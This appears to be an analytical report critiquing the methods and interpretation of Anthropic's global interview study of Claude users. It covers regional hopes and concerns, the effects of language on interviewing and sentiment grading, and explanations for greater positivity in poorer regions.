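Learning was the main hope of 14% of interviewees in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. Central Asia had fewer than 500 interviewees, so its margin of error is at least 3 points, which is too large to rank the two regions. Both are very probably above the worldwide figure. According to Anthropic, users in these regions see education as a way out of poverty, and they complain of too few teachers, high costs and people who keep knowledge to themselves. One Indian student has a professor who teaches 60 people and "won't entertain many questions", so the student asks AI instead, even at two in the morning.

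Poor schooling is a plausible explanation, but differences in the mix of users could produce the same gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that learning is the main hope of 30% of students and 6% of everyone else in every region. Learning would then be the main hope of 8.4% of interviewees in a region where 10% are students, and of 13.2% in a region where 30% are. Comparing students with students across regions would therefore be more informative.

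Hopes for entrepreneurship, at 9% worldwide, were strongest in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Anthropic interprets this as a wish for a "capital bypass mechanism", in which AI replaces the money, staff and infrastructure a new business normally needs. An entrepreneur in Cameroon who can't afford many failures said AI had brought them to a professional level in four fields at once, and called it "an equalizer". Another, in Uganda, said that "getting funding is very difficult" for someone based in Africa, so the only way into the market is to build technology that works. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* also uses both entrepreneurs to illustrate the regional contrast.

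Entrepreneurship is hard to separate from financial independence. Anthropic's definition of financial independence includes building a business, and one of its examples is an entrepreneur in Honduras who wants to relax while AI "builds the wealth". Someone who wants a business to escape poverty could be placed in either category, depending on the follow-up questions. Comparing regions on the two categories combined would be safer. Together they come to 18.4% worldwide, about the same as professional excellence.

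Life management (14% worldwide) was particularly common in North America and Oceania. Anthropic thinks people there lack attention more than time, which one interviewee called "cognitive scarcity rather than time poverty". An American in a creative industry wanted the kind of assistant the head of a large bank would have, who deals with needs before they become problems. The category also includes people who have trouble with planning, memory or finishing tasks, many of whom found AI especially useful. North America's figure would also be higher if people there are more likely to have a diagnosis for such difficulties, or more willing to mention one to an interviewer.

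In East Asia, 19% of interviewees hoped for personal transformation, compared with 14% worldwide, and 15% hoped for financial independence, compared with 10%. Both are the highest figures for any region. Each person was counted under only one of nine hopes, so these two together account for 34% of East Asian interviewees and 23% of all interviewees.

Worldwide, 24% of the people in the personal transformation category wanted a partner to think with, 21% wanted support with mental health, 8% wanted help with physical health and 5% (about 0.7% of all interviewees) wanted a romantic connection with AI. The mix could be different in East Asia, so the 19% alone doesn't show whether people there wanted a therapist, a coach or a companion.

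Anthropic noticed that East Asian users often linked money to family duty when they talked about financial independence. One Korean user wanted to pay for their parents' retirement. But people elsewhere talked about their families too. Anthropic's examples of life management include an American healthcare professional caring for dying parents, and a Colombian office worker was glad that AI had left time to cook with their mother. Family duty might be a stronger motive in East Asia, or East Asians might be more likely to fulfill it with money.

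The interpretations of entrepreneurship, learning, life management and family duty are all based on quotations that Anthropic had Claude select. A quotation shows that at least one person holds a view, but not how common the view is or whether it is rarer in other regions. Claude could test the family duty interpretation much better by counting how many of the people hoping for financial independence mentioned their parents in each region.

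Anthropic also generalizes that people in wealthier regions want AI to manage the complexity of life, while people in developing regions want it to create opportunity. This fits North America and Sub-Saharan Africa but fits East Asia poorly. Many of the East Asian interviewees probably lived in Japan and South Korea, which are rich, yet the region has the highest figure for financial independence, which is surely a hope about opportunity.

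### What people worried about

These shares overlap because one person could raise several concerns.

| Concern | What it covers | Worldwide share |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Errors, invented facts and the work of checking them | 26.7% |
| Jobs and economy | Unemployment, stagnant wages and inequality | 22.3% |
| Autonomy and agency | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive, forced use of AI | 21.9% |
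| Cognitive atrophy | Loss of skills and critical thinking | 16.3% |
| Governance | Missing laws, unclear liability, too little democratic oversight | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | Deepfakes, propaganda, loss of a shared reality | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | Mass monitoring, exploitation of data, authoritarian control | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | Hacking, fraud and weapons | 13.0% |
| Meaning and creativity | Loss of purpose, less value placed on human expression | 11.7% |
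| Overrestriction | Safety limits that block legitimate uses | 11.7% |
| Wellbeing and dependency | Loneliness, compulsive use, preferring AI to people | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy | AI that agrees too readily and encourages delusions | 10.8% |
| Existential risk | Uncontrollable AI, human extinction | 6.7% |

Less common worries included bias and discrimination (5%), the environment (4%) and harm to children and other vulnerable people (3%).

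The next table shows the regional differences Anthropic highlights. The ratio is the regional share divided by the worldwide share, so 1.00 means people in the region raised the concern as often as interviewees worldwide.

| Region | Concern | Regional share | Worldwide share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Governance | 18% | 14.7% | 1.22 |
| Oceania | Governance | 19% | 14.7% | 1.29 |
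| Western Europe | Surveillance and privacy | 17% | 13.1% | 1.30 |
| East Asia | Governance | 12% | 14.7% | 0.82 |
| East Asia | Surveillance and privacy | 7% | 13.1% | 0.53 |
| East Asia | Cognitive atrophy | 18% | 16.3% | 1.10 |
| East Asia | Meaning and creativity | 13% | 11.7% | 1.11 |

This table draws from 264 regional percentages (nine hopes and thirteen concerns in each of twelve regions), and about 13 of those would fall outside their margins of error by chance alone. But every gap in the table is about twice its margin or more, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

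An Australian marketer, for example, asked how anyone could develop a technology responsibly before understanding what it can do. A Dutch office worker feared that if AI is built for ads and spying, "everything around me becomes smart in a way that slightly works against me". A South Korean who got excellent grades using AI's answers admitted, "I just memorized what AI gave me". An American heavy user similarly complained that they now struggle to put their ideas into words.

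Concern about jobs ranged from 16% in Central Asia to 25% in North America. It was close to the worldwide figure of 22% in Southern and Eastern Europe (22.1%) and East Asia (21.9%), and lower in the Middle East (19.9%), Southeast Asia (19.3%), Latin America (18.5%) and North Africa (18.2%).

### Who raised no concern at all

About 11% of interviewees expressed no concern. The figure was 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in both Central and South Asia, roughly double the 8% in North America and Oceania and the 9% in Western Europe.

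According to Anthropic, people without concerns tended to see AI as a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or to trust that society would adapt to any problems. Some surely held these considered views, but many may just have been tired by that point in the interview. The 11% without concerns is suspiciously close to the 11.9% who, by Hybrid Horizons' figures, gave no substantive answer about concerns.

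If so, the regional gap may partly reflect how people took the interview. Someone typing on a phone or using a slow connection has reason to keep the last answers short. Politeness toward the interviewer could also matter.

Anthropic may also have removed some of the shortest interviews. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* reports that the company used Claude to filter 112,846 responses down to 80,508, which would mean discarding 29%, but it doesn't explain the criterion. If the filter removed more interviews in some regions than in others, it would change the no-concern figures, though it's hard to guess in which direction.

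### When every concern falls at once

Anthropic notes that concerns are broadly lower in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and South and Central America, so a low figure for any one concern in those regions is hard to interpret. For example, if people in a hypothetical region had the same mix of concerns as interviewees worldwide but raised an average of 1.7 each instead of 2.3, the share of people raising each concern would be 74% of the worldwide share.

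| Concern | Worldwide | Invented region | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | 19.7% | −7.0 | 0.74 |
| Jobs and economy | 22.3% | 16.5% | −5.8 | 0.74 |
| Governance | 14.7% | 10.9% | −3.8 | 0.74 |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | 5.0% | −1.7 | 0.74 |

People in this region mentioned fewer worries, but the ratio is the same for every worry, and so is the ranking. The difference in points is much larger for unreliability than for extinction only because more people mention unreliability. It doesn't mean that people in this region are especially calm about unreliability.

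For the six regions with a published share of people who raised no concerns, the jobs figures can be partly corrected by dividing the share who worried about jobs by the share who raised any concern. This gives the share who worried about jobs among people with at least one concern.

| Region | No concern | Jobs concern, all interviewees | Jobs concern, people with any concern |
|---|---|---|---|
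| North America | 8% | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| Oceania | 8% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Western Europe | 9% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| South Asia | 17% | 21.5% | 25.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18% | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Central Asia | 17% | 15.9% | 19.2% |
| Worldwide | 11% | 22.3% | 25.1% |

Leaving out the people with no concerns shrinks the gap in concern about jobs between North America and Sub-Saharan Africa from 6.4 points to 4.5. South Asia moves from slightly below Western Europe to slightly above it, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Leaving these people out is right only if they had worries but were too tired or hurried to mention them. That is probably true of some but not all of them, so the two jobs columns are best treated as a range.

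This correction doesn't help with people who mention one concern instead of three. For that, the useful measure is a concern's share of all the concerns that people in a region raised, compared with the same share worldwide:

$$\text{emphasis} = \frac{s_r / m_r}{s / m}$$

Here $s_r$ is the percentage of interviewees in the region who raised the concern, $m_r$ is the average number of concerns per interviewee there, and $s$ and $m$ are the worldwide equivalents. For jobs, $s/m$ is 22.3% divided by 2.3, so jobs made up about 9.7% of all concerns raised worldwide. In Sub-Saharan Africa, $s_r$ is 18.2%. If people there raised 2.1 concerns each, jobs would make up 8.7% of their concerns, and the emphasis would be 0.89. If they raised 1.7 each, jobs would make up 10.7%, and the emphasis would be 1.10. The emphasis would be above 1 if they raised fewer than about 1.9 concerns each.

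Anthropic says that interviewees in lower- and middle-income regions were less concerned about jobs, and also that their worries lean toward unreliability and jobs and away from more abstract subjects, such as governance, misinformation, loss of meaning and existential risk. Both can be true because the first claim is about how many people raised the concern and the second is about its place among their concerns. For example, jobs could be a less common worry in Sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere and still be a larger part of what people there worry about.

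Short answers could also make people seem more practical-minded than they are. Suppose two regions each have 100 interviewees, with the same mix of worries. In both, 60 people think first of unreliability and 40 think first of jobs. If the conversation continues, half of each group adds governance and the other half adds loss of meaning. In one region everyone continues, and in the other only half do, evenly across the groups.

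| Concern | Everyone continues | Half stop after one concern |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 60% | 60% |
| Governance | 50% | 25% |
| Meaning and creativity | 50% | 25% |
| Jobs and economy | 40% | 40% |

People in the second region now seem to care about practical problems but not abstract ones. Using ratios or ranks doesn't fix this, because the shares for governance and meaning halve while the others stay the same. Anthropic would need to compare the first concern each person raised, or compare only people who raised the same number of concerns. The real interviews may not have worked like this, but unreliability and jobs are the two most common concerns worldwide and seem likely to come to mind early.

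Another weakness of ranks is that many concerns are almost tied. Misinformation, surveillance and malicious use are within 0.6 percentage points of one another worldwide, and the four concerns ranked from meaning to sycophancy are within 0.9. In a region with 2,000 interviewees, the margin of error on a share of 11% is about 1.4 points, so a concern could easily move up or down two or three places by chance.

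Giving people a list of concerns to choose from would reduce the problem, since they wouldn't have to think of them unprompted, but it would also produce much higher figures. When Anthropic polled Americans using a list of 20 possible harms, 64% chose job loss, while 25% of North American interviewees brought up jobs themselves. The two groups are very different, but the gap is so large that the list probably explains much of it.

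### Is the West worried about control and East Asia about the self?

Anthropic says the West worries about "who owns and controls AI", while East Asia worries more about what using it means for people personally. Short answers alone can't explain the East Asian pattern, though they could explain the low figures in poorer regions. They would lower all the shares, but two of East Asia's ratios are above 1, and its jobs concern is almost exactly average.

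However, East Asian users stand out mainly because they seldom mentioned surveillance. They also mentioned personal effects more often than users worldwide, but that difference is smaller. If the region's roughly 10,000 interviewees had matched the worldwide shares, about 610 more would have mentioned surveillance and 270 more governance, while about 170 fewer would have mentioned cognitive atrophy and 130 fewer loss of meaning.

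The ranks support Anthropic's summary slightly more. Loss of meaning ranks below both governance and surveillance worldwide, but above both in East Asia. Cognitive atrophy also ranks above governance in East Asia, but it does so worldwide too. Wellbeing and dependency, which covers loneliness and compulsive use, is at least as personal as either of these concerns, but Anthropic doesn't mention it among the region's distinctive concerns.

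"The West" is also a loose description of who worries about governance. North America supplied 29% of the interviewees, so it pulls up the worldwide figure. Subtracting North America, Oceania and East Asia from the worldwide total leaves nine regions, including Western Europe, that average about 13%. That is much closer to East Asia's 12% than to North America's 18%. Western Europe could be above that average, but its standout concern is surveillance. North America and Oceania therefore differ from most of the world on governance, while East Asia is the main exception on surveillance.

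Governance covers laws, liability and oversight, and surveillance covers what governments and companies do with data, so neither category is really about who owns AI. The category closest to "control" is autonomy and agency, which 22% of interviewees raised. But it mixes the two sides of Anthropic's contrast, because it includes both a worry about institutions, that AI systems make decisions without oversight, and a personal worry, that people become passive. A Japanese student in this category felt that Claude was drawing the line between the two of them, and that even the student's own words no longer seemed like their own opinion. Splitting the category in two and comparing the regions again would test the contrast more fairly than the published figures allow.

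The question about concerns may also have shaped the regional pattern, because it asked what might run contrary to the person's own vision. Someone who hopes AI will help them grow as a person is likely to think of ways it could weaken them, such as by doing their thinking for them. East Asia had the highest share of people with that hope, which may partly explain why people there mentioned cognitive atrophy and loss of meaning slightly more often. Anthropic could check this by comparing people in different regions who had the same hope. If East Asians who wanted professional excellence also mentioned cognitive atrophy more often than North Americans with the same hope, the difference in hopes could not be the whole explanation.

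## What can the study say about differences between languages?

The published results show almost nothing about differences between languages. They don't show, for example, whether people who answered in Spanish were more positive than people who answered in German. Anthropic reports that the interviews took place in 70 languages, but its article gives figures for sentiment, hopes and concerns only by region, by country or for the whole sample. It labels quotations with a country and often an occupation. The April economics analysis splits the same interviews by occupation and career stage.

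Language still matters for the comparisons Anthropic did publish, because it can change a score. Claude may interview people differently in different languages, people may answer differently, and Claude may grade the answers differently. Any of these would look like a difference between countries on Anthropic's map.

Even a full table by language would help only with the languages that have the most interviews. If ten languages accounted for 90% of the interviews, the other sixty would average about 134 each, and the margin of error on a typical positive share would be about 8 percentage points.

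### Why a country's figure is not a language's figure

Spanish-speaking interviewees could live in Mexico, Argentina, Spain or the United States. Latin America's positive share includes Brazilians, most of whom presumably answered in Portuguese. The figure for Southern and Eastern Europe, which presumably includes Spain, combines speakers of Spanish, Italian, Polish, Greek and many other languages.

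English is even more spread out. It is the main language of the United Kingdom and the United States, and many users in India and Sub-Saharan Africa, who were more positive, probably also interviewed in English. Much of the gap between the least and most positive regions may therefore be between people who all answered in English.

Conversely, a single national figure can average over several languages. Users in India could have answered in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, English or several other languages, and users in Switzerland could have used German, French or Italian.

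Bilingual users make differences between languages harder to interpret because they choose which language to be interviewed in. In a hypothetical country, for example, all 1,000 interviewees speak both English and a local language.

| Language chosen | Interviewees | Positive share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 62% |
| Local language | 400 | 80% |
| Both | 1,000 | 69.2% |

The table would look the same under at least two explanations of the 18-point gap between English and the local language. Software engineers who fear for their jobs may prefer English while shopkeepers prefer the local language, in which case the gap is a difference between occupations and language has no effect. Or the two groups may feel the same about AI, and Claude may rate answers in the local language more generously. In that case, if another 200 people switched to English, the country's positive share would fall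 to 65.6% without anyone changing their mind.

Two comparisons would help separate language from country. Spanish interviews from Spain and Mexico share a language, so a gap between them would have to come mostly from something else. German and French speakers in Switzerland share a national economy and legal system, so a gap between their interviews would be evidence for an effect of language, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

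### How Claude behaves in different languages

The best evidence on Claude's behaviour is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. The sample included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude then marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in its own responses. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, then reduced these marks to four scales.

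Claude's responses differed most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigor. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, more humour and more praise for people's ideas. It leaned most toward rigor in English and Russian, challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

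An interviewer could easily have the same effect. People may stay cheerful if the interviewer praises their hopes, but start adding qualifications if it asks for evidence. Claude also tended to be briefer in Arabic. If it therefore asked fewer follow-up questions, Arabic speakers would have had fewer chances to mention a second or third concern.

But Claude's manner in different languages only loosely matches the regional pattern in sentiment. Sentiment is above average in South Asia, North Africa and the Middle East, where many people speak Hindi or Arabic, but also in Central Asia, where Russian is common. It is highest in Sub-Saharan Africa, where many interviewees probably used English, one of the languages in which Claude was most rigorous. Claude's warmth could raise sentiment by a few points in some countries, but it probably doesn't explain the overall divide.

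The July study also differs from the December interviews because its conversations date from May 2026, its models are newer, and its users were asking for help, whereas the interviewer was following a script. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. The Decoder points out that the model assigning the labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6, belongs to the family under study, and that Anthropic tested the labels for language bias but couldn't fully rule it out. If Sonnet labels warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, some of the reported difference comes from the labelling.

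Little independent evidence is available to compare with this. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude's responses in six languages and described one Romanian response as "culturally neutralized". A single researcher made these judgements and, according to the paper, no second assessor checked them.

### How people answer in different languages

Some people tend to agree with whatever is put to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and some prefer the ends of a scale to the middle. These habits, known as response styles, have little to do with the question being asked, and they vary between cultures. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Acquiescence is also more common among older and less educated people, so a difference between two countries'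 samples may reflect the respondents' age and education as well as where they live.

Researchers can separate the effects of language and culture by assigning the language at random. The largest such experiment in this report is from Harzing (2005), *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* Harzing and collaborators in 24 countries gave 3,419 students a questionnaire with 68 questions about cultural values, the ideal job and reasons for picking a course. In each country, half of the students got it in English and half in their native language.

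On 64 of the 68 questions, the differences between countries were smaller in the English version, and the reduction was statistically significant for 58 of those. The table gives some of the results as F-values, which compare the variation between countries with the variation among students in the same country. A higher F-value means that the countries are further apart.

| Question | F-value, native language | F-value, English |
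|---|---|---|
| People who rely on themselves will be successful | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| It is best to live for the moment | 18.0 | 4.6 |
| How important is it that a job lets you serve your country? | 30.3 | 15.5 |
| Do you choose a course because the lecturer has a good reputation? | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| A hierarchy of authority is the best form of organization | 11.3 | 12.6 |

Harzing attributes the effect to people unconsciously adjusting their answers to the culture they associate with a language. But the effect also appeared in the questions about choosing courses, which Harzing had expected to be neutral. If many Claude users in non-English-speaking countries chose English for the December interviews and reacted the same way, the published gaps between countries would be smaller than the true ones.

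A later experiment, reported in *Language effects in international mail surveys* (Harzing, 2018), found that the format of the question matters. Answering in English reduced the differences between countries less on seven-point scales than on five-point ones, and less still when people ranked solutions to a described problem. This advantage doesn't carry over to Anthropic's seven-point scale, because Claude did the rating rather than the people interviewed. But assigning each person a single main hope is a little like ranking, so the hopes may be safer to compare across languages than the sentiment scores.

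Answering in a foreign language can also make people more likely to say yes. Hu, Suitner and Navarrete (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, randomly assigned 413 native Italian speakers to Italian or English and asked them to mark each of 100 personality traits as "It's me" or "It's not me". Half the traits were roughly opposite to the other half. The first experiment found no significant difference, but people may have rejected English words they didn't know. The second and third left those words out, and people claimed more of the traits in English. (One sentence in the third experiment's results gives the opposite direction, but its statistics and the paper's discussion agree with the second experiment.) The effect was small. If 50% of answers in English were "It's me", the second experiment's odds ratio of 0.86 would imply about 46% in Italian.

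Participants took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the difference was larger in English. Hu and colleagues conclude that saying no takes more mental effort, and that people have less mental capacity to spare when using a foreign language.

Results from Malaysia suggest that not every second language has this effect. Chee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Answering tendencies on questionnaires*, had 111 multilingual Malaysians fill in the same psychological questionnaires in English and in either Malay or Mandarin. On a questionnaire about coping with stress, people agreed more readily in Malay and gave more extreme answers in English, but their scores in the two languages did not differ. Several scores were higher in Mandarin than in English, and on two other questionnaires language made no difference. A correction factor from one pair of languages therefore can't be applied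 to all 70 languages in Anthropic's interviews.

Anthropic's interviewees also answered in their own words instead of choosing from fixed options. Acquiescence would have to enter in other ways, such as when the interviewer asks for a time when AI felt like a step toward the person's vision. Someone struggling in a second language may find it easier to mention a small success than to explain why there hasn't been one. Habits of emphasis also matter, because "not bad" can be high praise from an English speaker, and a grader who takes it literally will give it a 4.

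### How accurately models grade different languages

Anthropic's published tests of an earlier sentiment classifier used three collections of English texts, so they did not measure its accuracy in any other language. Other researchers have since tested Claude and similar models more widely.

Claude classifies sentiment well in languages with plenty of training text. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested models on product reviews and found that Claude labelled 96.4% correctly in French and 96.0% in Japanese. But in French, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were all better at recognising negative reviews than positive ones. The French test had 250 reviews of each kind, so Claude made 18 mistakes, and the published size of the bias implies that 15 to 17 of them were positive reviews it labelled negative. Claude would therefore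 have reported that about 47% of the reviews were positive, when exactly half were. That 3-point error is larger than most of the differences between the countries in Western Europe.

Accuracy can be much worse for languages with little training text, often called low-resource languages. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored about 84% on English sentiment and about 67% on low-resource languages. These are F1 scores, which fall when a model misses texts that belong in a category or puts the wrong ones in it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models have probably narrowed the gap.

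A bias towards higher scores in some languages would matter more than low accuracy, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports such a bias. Language models scored chatbot answers from 1 to 5 in many languages, and the scores tended to be higher in languages with less training text. If Claude had the same bias when rating sentiment, it would rate interviews in Swahili or Uzbek too positively, and poorer regions would look more enthusiastic than they are. However, the paper did not test Claude, and the models it tested were judging the quality of answers, not people's feelings. The bias would also explain little of Latin America's high share of positive sentiment, because Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of training text.

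Some of the evidence points the other way. *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025) used a model to find attacks on opponents in 18 million tweets from 19 countries. The model performed about as well as human coders in every language tested, without language-specific instructions, although Hungarian was harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text coding from 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowdworkers. Recent models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and the disagreements clustered on the same difficult texts. That study did not compare languages, but it suggests that disagreements over Anthropic's interviews would also cluster on the difficult ones, which are probably those with people who have mixed feelings and are close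 to the line between a 4 and a 5.

### What half a point would do

Suppose 200 people are interviewed in each of three languages, and all three groups have the same attitudes. Claude grades the interviews in the first language correctly. In the second, it scores half of the interviews at each level one point too high, except for the 7s, which can't go higher. In the third, it scores half of the interviews at each level one point too low, except for the 1s, which can't go lower.

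| Score | Correct grading | Half graded too high | Half graded too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 27 |
| 4 | 36 | 27 | 50 |
| 5 | 64 | 50 | 57 |
| 6 | 50 | 57 | 35 |
| 7 | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Average score | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Positive share | 67% | 76% | 51% |

Raising scores in the second language by about half a point on average increases the positive share from 67% to 76%, a difference roughly equal to the gap between the whole sample and Sub-Saharan Africa. Of the 200 people in that language, 36 should have had a 4, and 18 of them get a 5 instead, which adds 9 percentage points to the positive share. Lowering scores has a larger effect, removing 32 people from the positive group, because there are more 5s than 4s.

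Even if Claude graded only a tenth of the interviews one point too high, the positive share would rise by 1.8 percentage points, and if it graded a tenth one point too low, the share would fall by 3.2. These figures are based on an invented distribution, and the effects would be smaller if fewer people were near the cut-off or if a country's interviews were in several languages. For example, if 40% of a country's interviews were in the generously graded language, the 9-point error would add 3.6 percentage points to the national figure.

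### What would make the languages comparable

Comparing scores fairly across languages requires measurement equivalence, meaning that a 5 in Korean stands for the same attitude as a 5 in Portuguese. Claude could rank the interviews correctly within each language without meeting this requirement. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high ranks the days of the week correctly by temperature, but its readings can't be fairly compared with those from another city.

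Few studies with AI interviewers have checked whether their results are comparable across languages. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) also let participants choose their language, but states that it did not evaluate whether meanings, translations or summaries were equivalent across languages.

One test would be to have native speakers grade a random sample of transcripts in each language without seeing Claude's scores, then calculate the average difference between their scores and Claude's for each language. If individual differences typically varied by about one point, 100 transcripts would measure that average to within 0.2 points, and 400 would measure it to within 0.1. Twenty languages with 100 transcripts each and two coders per transcript would take about 330 hours at five minutes a reading. That is manageable, but *Toward Responsible and Epistemically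 Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes good human labels in many languages as the bottleneck that leads researchers to use models. Some coders would also need to be bilingual and grade transcripts in both languages, because Korean and Brazilian coders, for example, may have different ideas of what counts as enthusiasm.

Another test would be to translate the same transcripts into many languages and have Claude grade every copy. Since every copy of a transcript comes from the same person, a consistent gap between languages would have to come from the grading or the translation. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that translation changed models' answers more than rewording did. On a stereotype test where models chose between two continuations of a text, they made the same choice 65–74% of the time when an item was reworded in the same language, but only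 54–63% of the time when it was translated. Unrelated choices would have matched 50–53% of the time. Anthropic would therefore also need to grade reworded copies, to see how much scores change when the language stays the same. Using a second model would be a weak check, because different models reacted to the translated items in similar ways.

Neither of these tests covers the interview itself. To test that, Anthropic could invite bilingual users to take the interview twice, once in each language. *Hablo Inglés y Español* used this design with bilingual Latinos in the United States, who answered in one language and then in the other about a week later. The researchers varied which language came first so that practice wouldn't favour either one.

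Survey researchers also use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. One might read: "Maria uses AI every day and it saves her an hour, but she worries that it will cost her daughter a job. How positive is Maria about AI, from 1 to 7?" Suppose Portuguese speakers give Maria 5.5 on average and themselves 5.4, while German speakers give Maria 5.0 and themselves 4.9. The Portuguese speakers rate both Maria and themselves half a point higher, so the two groups probably feel the same about AI and use the numbers differently.

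The method works only if people understand Maria's situation in the same way and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. It also requires interviewees to rate their own attitudes, which would bring back the response styles that an open conversation partly avoids. To reduce these, *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* recommends scales without a midpoint and a mix of positive and negative statements. Without a midpoint, though, people with mixed feelings about AI would have to pick a side. Some differences may also depend more on whether people answer in their native language than on which language they use. In a Finnish survey on health information, *Health equity through health literacy* found that native speakers of Finnish and Russian used the answer scale in similar ways, while people answering in a second language spread their answers more evenly across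 it.

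## Why are users in poorer regions more positive?

Nobody has established the reason, but the most promising explanation is that Claude attracts a different kind of user in poorer countries, where far fewer people use it and those who do may be unusually keen. Interviewees in poorer regions also worried less about jobs, but that explains at most slightly more than half of the gap in sentiment, and probably much less.

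Anthropic suggests four explanations. Claude's users are probably early adopters, who tend to be excited about new technology. People in emerging economies tend to see technology as "a ladder up rather than a threat". Interviewees in poorer regions worried less about jobs, the concern that best predicted sentiment. AI may not yet be visible in much of the work there, so losing a job to it feels abstract, especially to people with more urgent money problems.

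Several of these explanations could be true at once, and differences in response style could add to the gap. Anthropic's article gives regional figures only for the explanation about jobs.

### Is AI a way up?

If this explanation is right, people who hope to learn, earn or start a business should be more positive than others in the same region. The gap between regions should also be smaller among people with the same hope. Anthropic has a main hope and a sentiment score for almost every interviewee, but its article doesn't analyze the two together.

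The evidence so far is quotations and regional differences in hopes. A Nigerian entrepreneur living "hand to mouth, zero savings" thought using AI more cleverly might help break that cycle. Hopes for entrepreneurship were strongest in mostly poorer regions.

East Asia doesn't fit this explanation well. It had the highest share of people hoping for financial independence, but only 65.5% of its interviewees were positive, the same as in North America. Wanting to get ahead is evidently not enough to make people positive about AI. They may also need to believe that AI will help them more than it helps their competitors.

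### Do regions that worry more about jobs feel worse about AI?

Generally, they do. This table shows the share of interviewees in each region who worried about jobs and the economy, and the share who were not positive about AI.

| Region | Worried about jobs | Not positive |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 24.6% | 34.5% |
| Oceania | 24.3% | 35.5% |
| Western Europe | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 22.1% | 34.0% |
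| East Asia | 21.9% | 34.5% |
| South Asia | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| Middle East | 19.9% | 29.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 19.3% | 28.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18.5% | 26.3% |
| North Africa | 18.2% | 30.6% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| Central Asia | 15.9% | 31.1% |

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfectly aligned). To calculate it, take each region's distance from the average on both measures and multiply the two distances. Latin America, for example, is 2.1 points below the average region on jobs worry and 4.9 below on the share not positive, so it contributes about 10.2. If $x_r$ is a region's jobs figure, $y_r$ is its share not positive, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

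$$r = \frac{\sum (x_r-\bar{x})(y_r-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_r-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y_r-\bar{y})^2}} \approx \frac{79.8}{\sqrt{78.2 \times 153.4}} \approx 0.73$$

This counts every region equally. Weighting by the number of interviewees raises the correlation to about 0.82.

Central Asia is the main exception. It had the lowest share of people worried about jobs, but its share of people who were not positive about AI was close to the regional average. Without Central Asia, the unweighted correlation rises to 0.87. The exception may be partly due to chance, because the region had fewer than 500 interviewees.

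Twelve regions are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If they were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.27 to 0.92.

Most of the correlation between worry about jobs and sentiment comes from the divide between richer and poorer regions. Among the five least positive regions, the correlation is 0.30. Among the other seven, it is 0.05, or 0.58 without Central Asia. Other things that differ between rich and poor regions, such as the age of the population or the speed of internet connections, might therefore correlate with sentiment about as well as worry about jobs does.

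The same share of interviewees in North Africa and Sub-Saharan Africa worried about jobs, but the share who weren't positive about AI differed by 6.4 percentage points, more than half the gap between the most and least positive regions. The margin of error on that difference is about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Why a pattern between regions may not hold for people

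The regional table doesn't show that people who worry about jobs feel less positive about AI. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. In these two invented regions, people who worry about jobs are more positive than people who don't, even though the region with more worried people is less positive overall.

| Invented region | Worried about jobs | Not positive among the worried | Not positive among the others | Not positive overall |
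|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 25% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Poorer | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |

The richer region has more people who are worried and more who are not positive. But within each region, worried people are more positive than the rest, perhaps because they use AI most and have seen what it can do. Something other than worry makes everyone in the richer region less positive.

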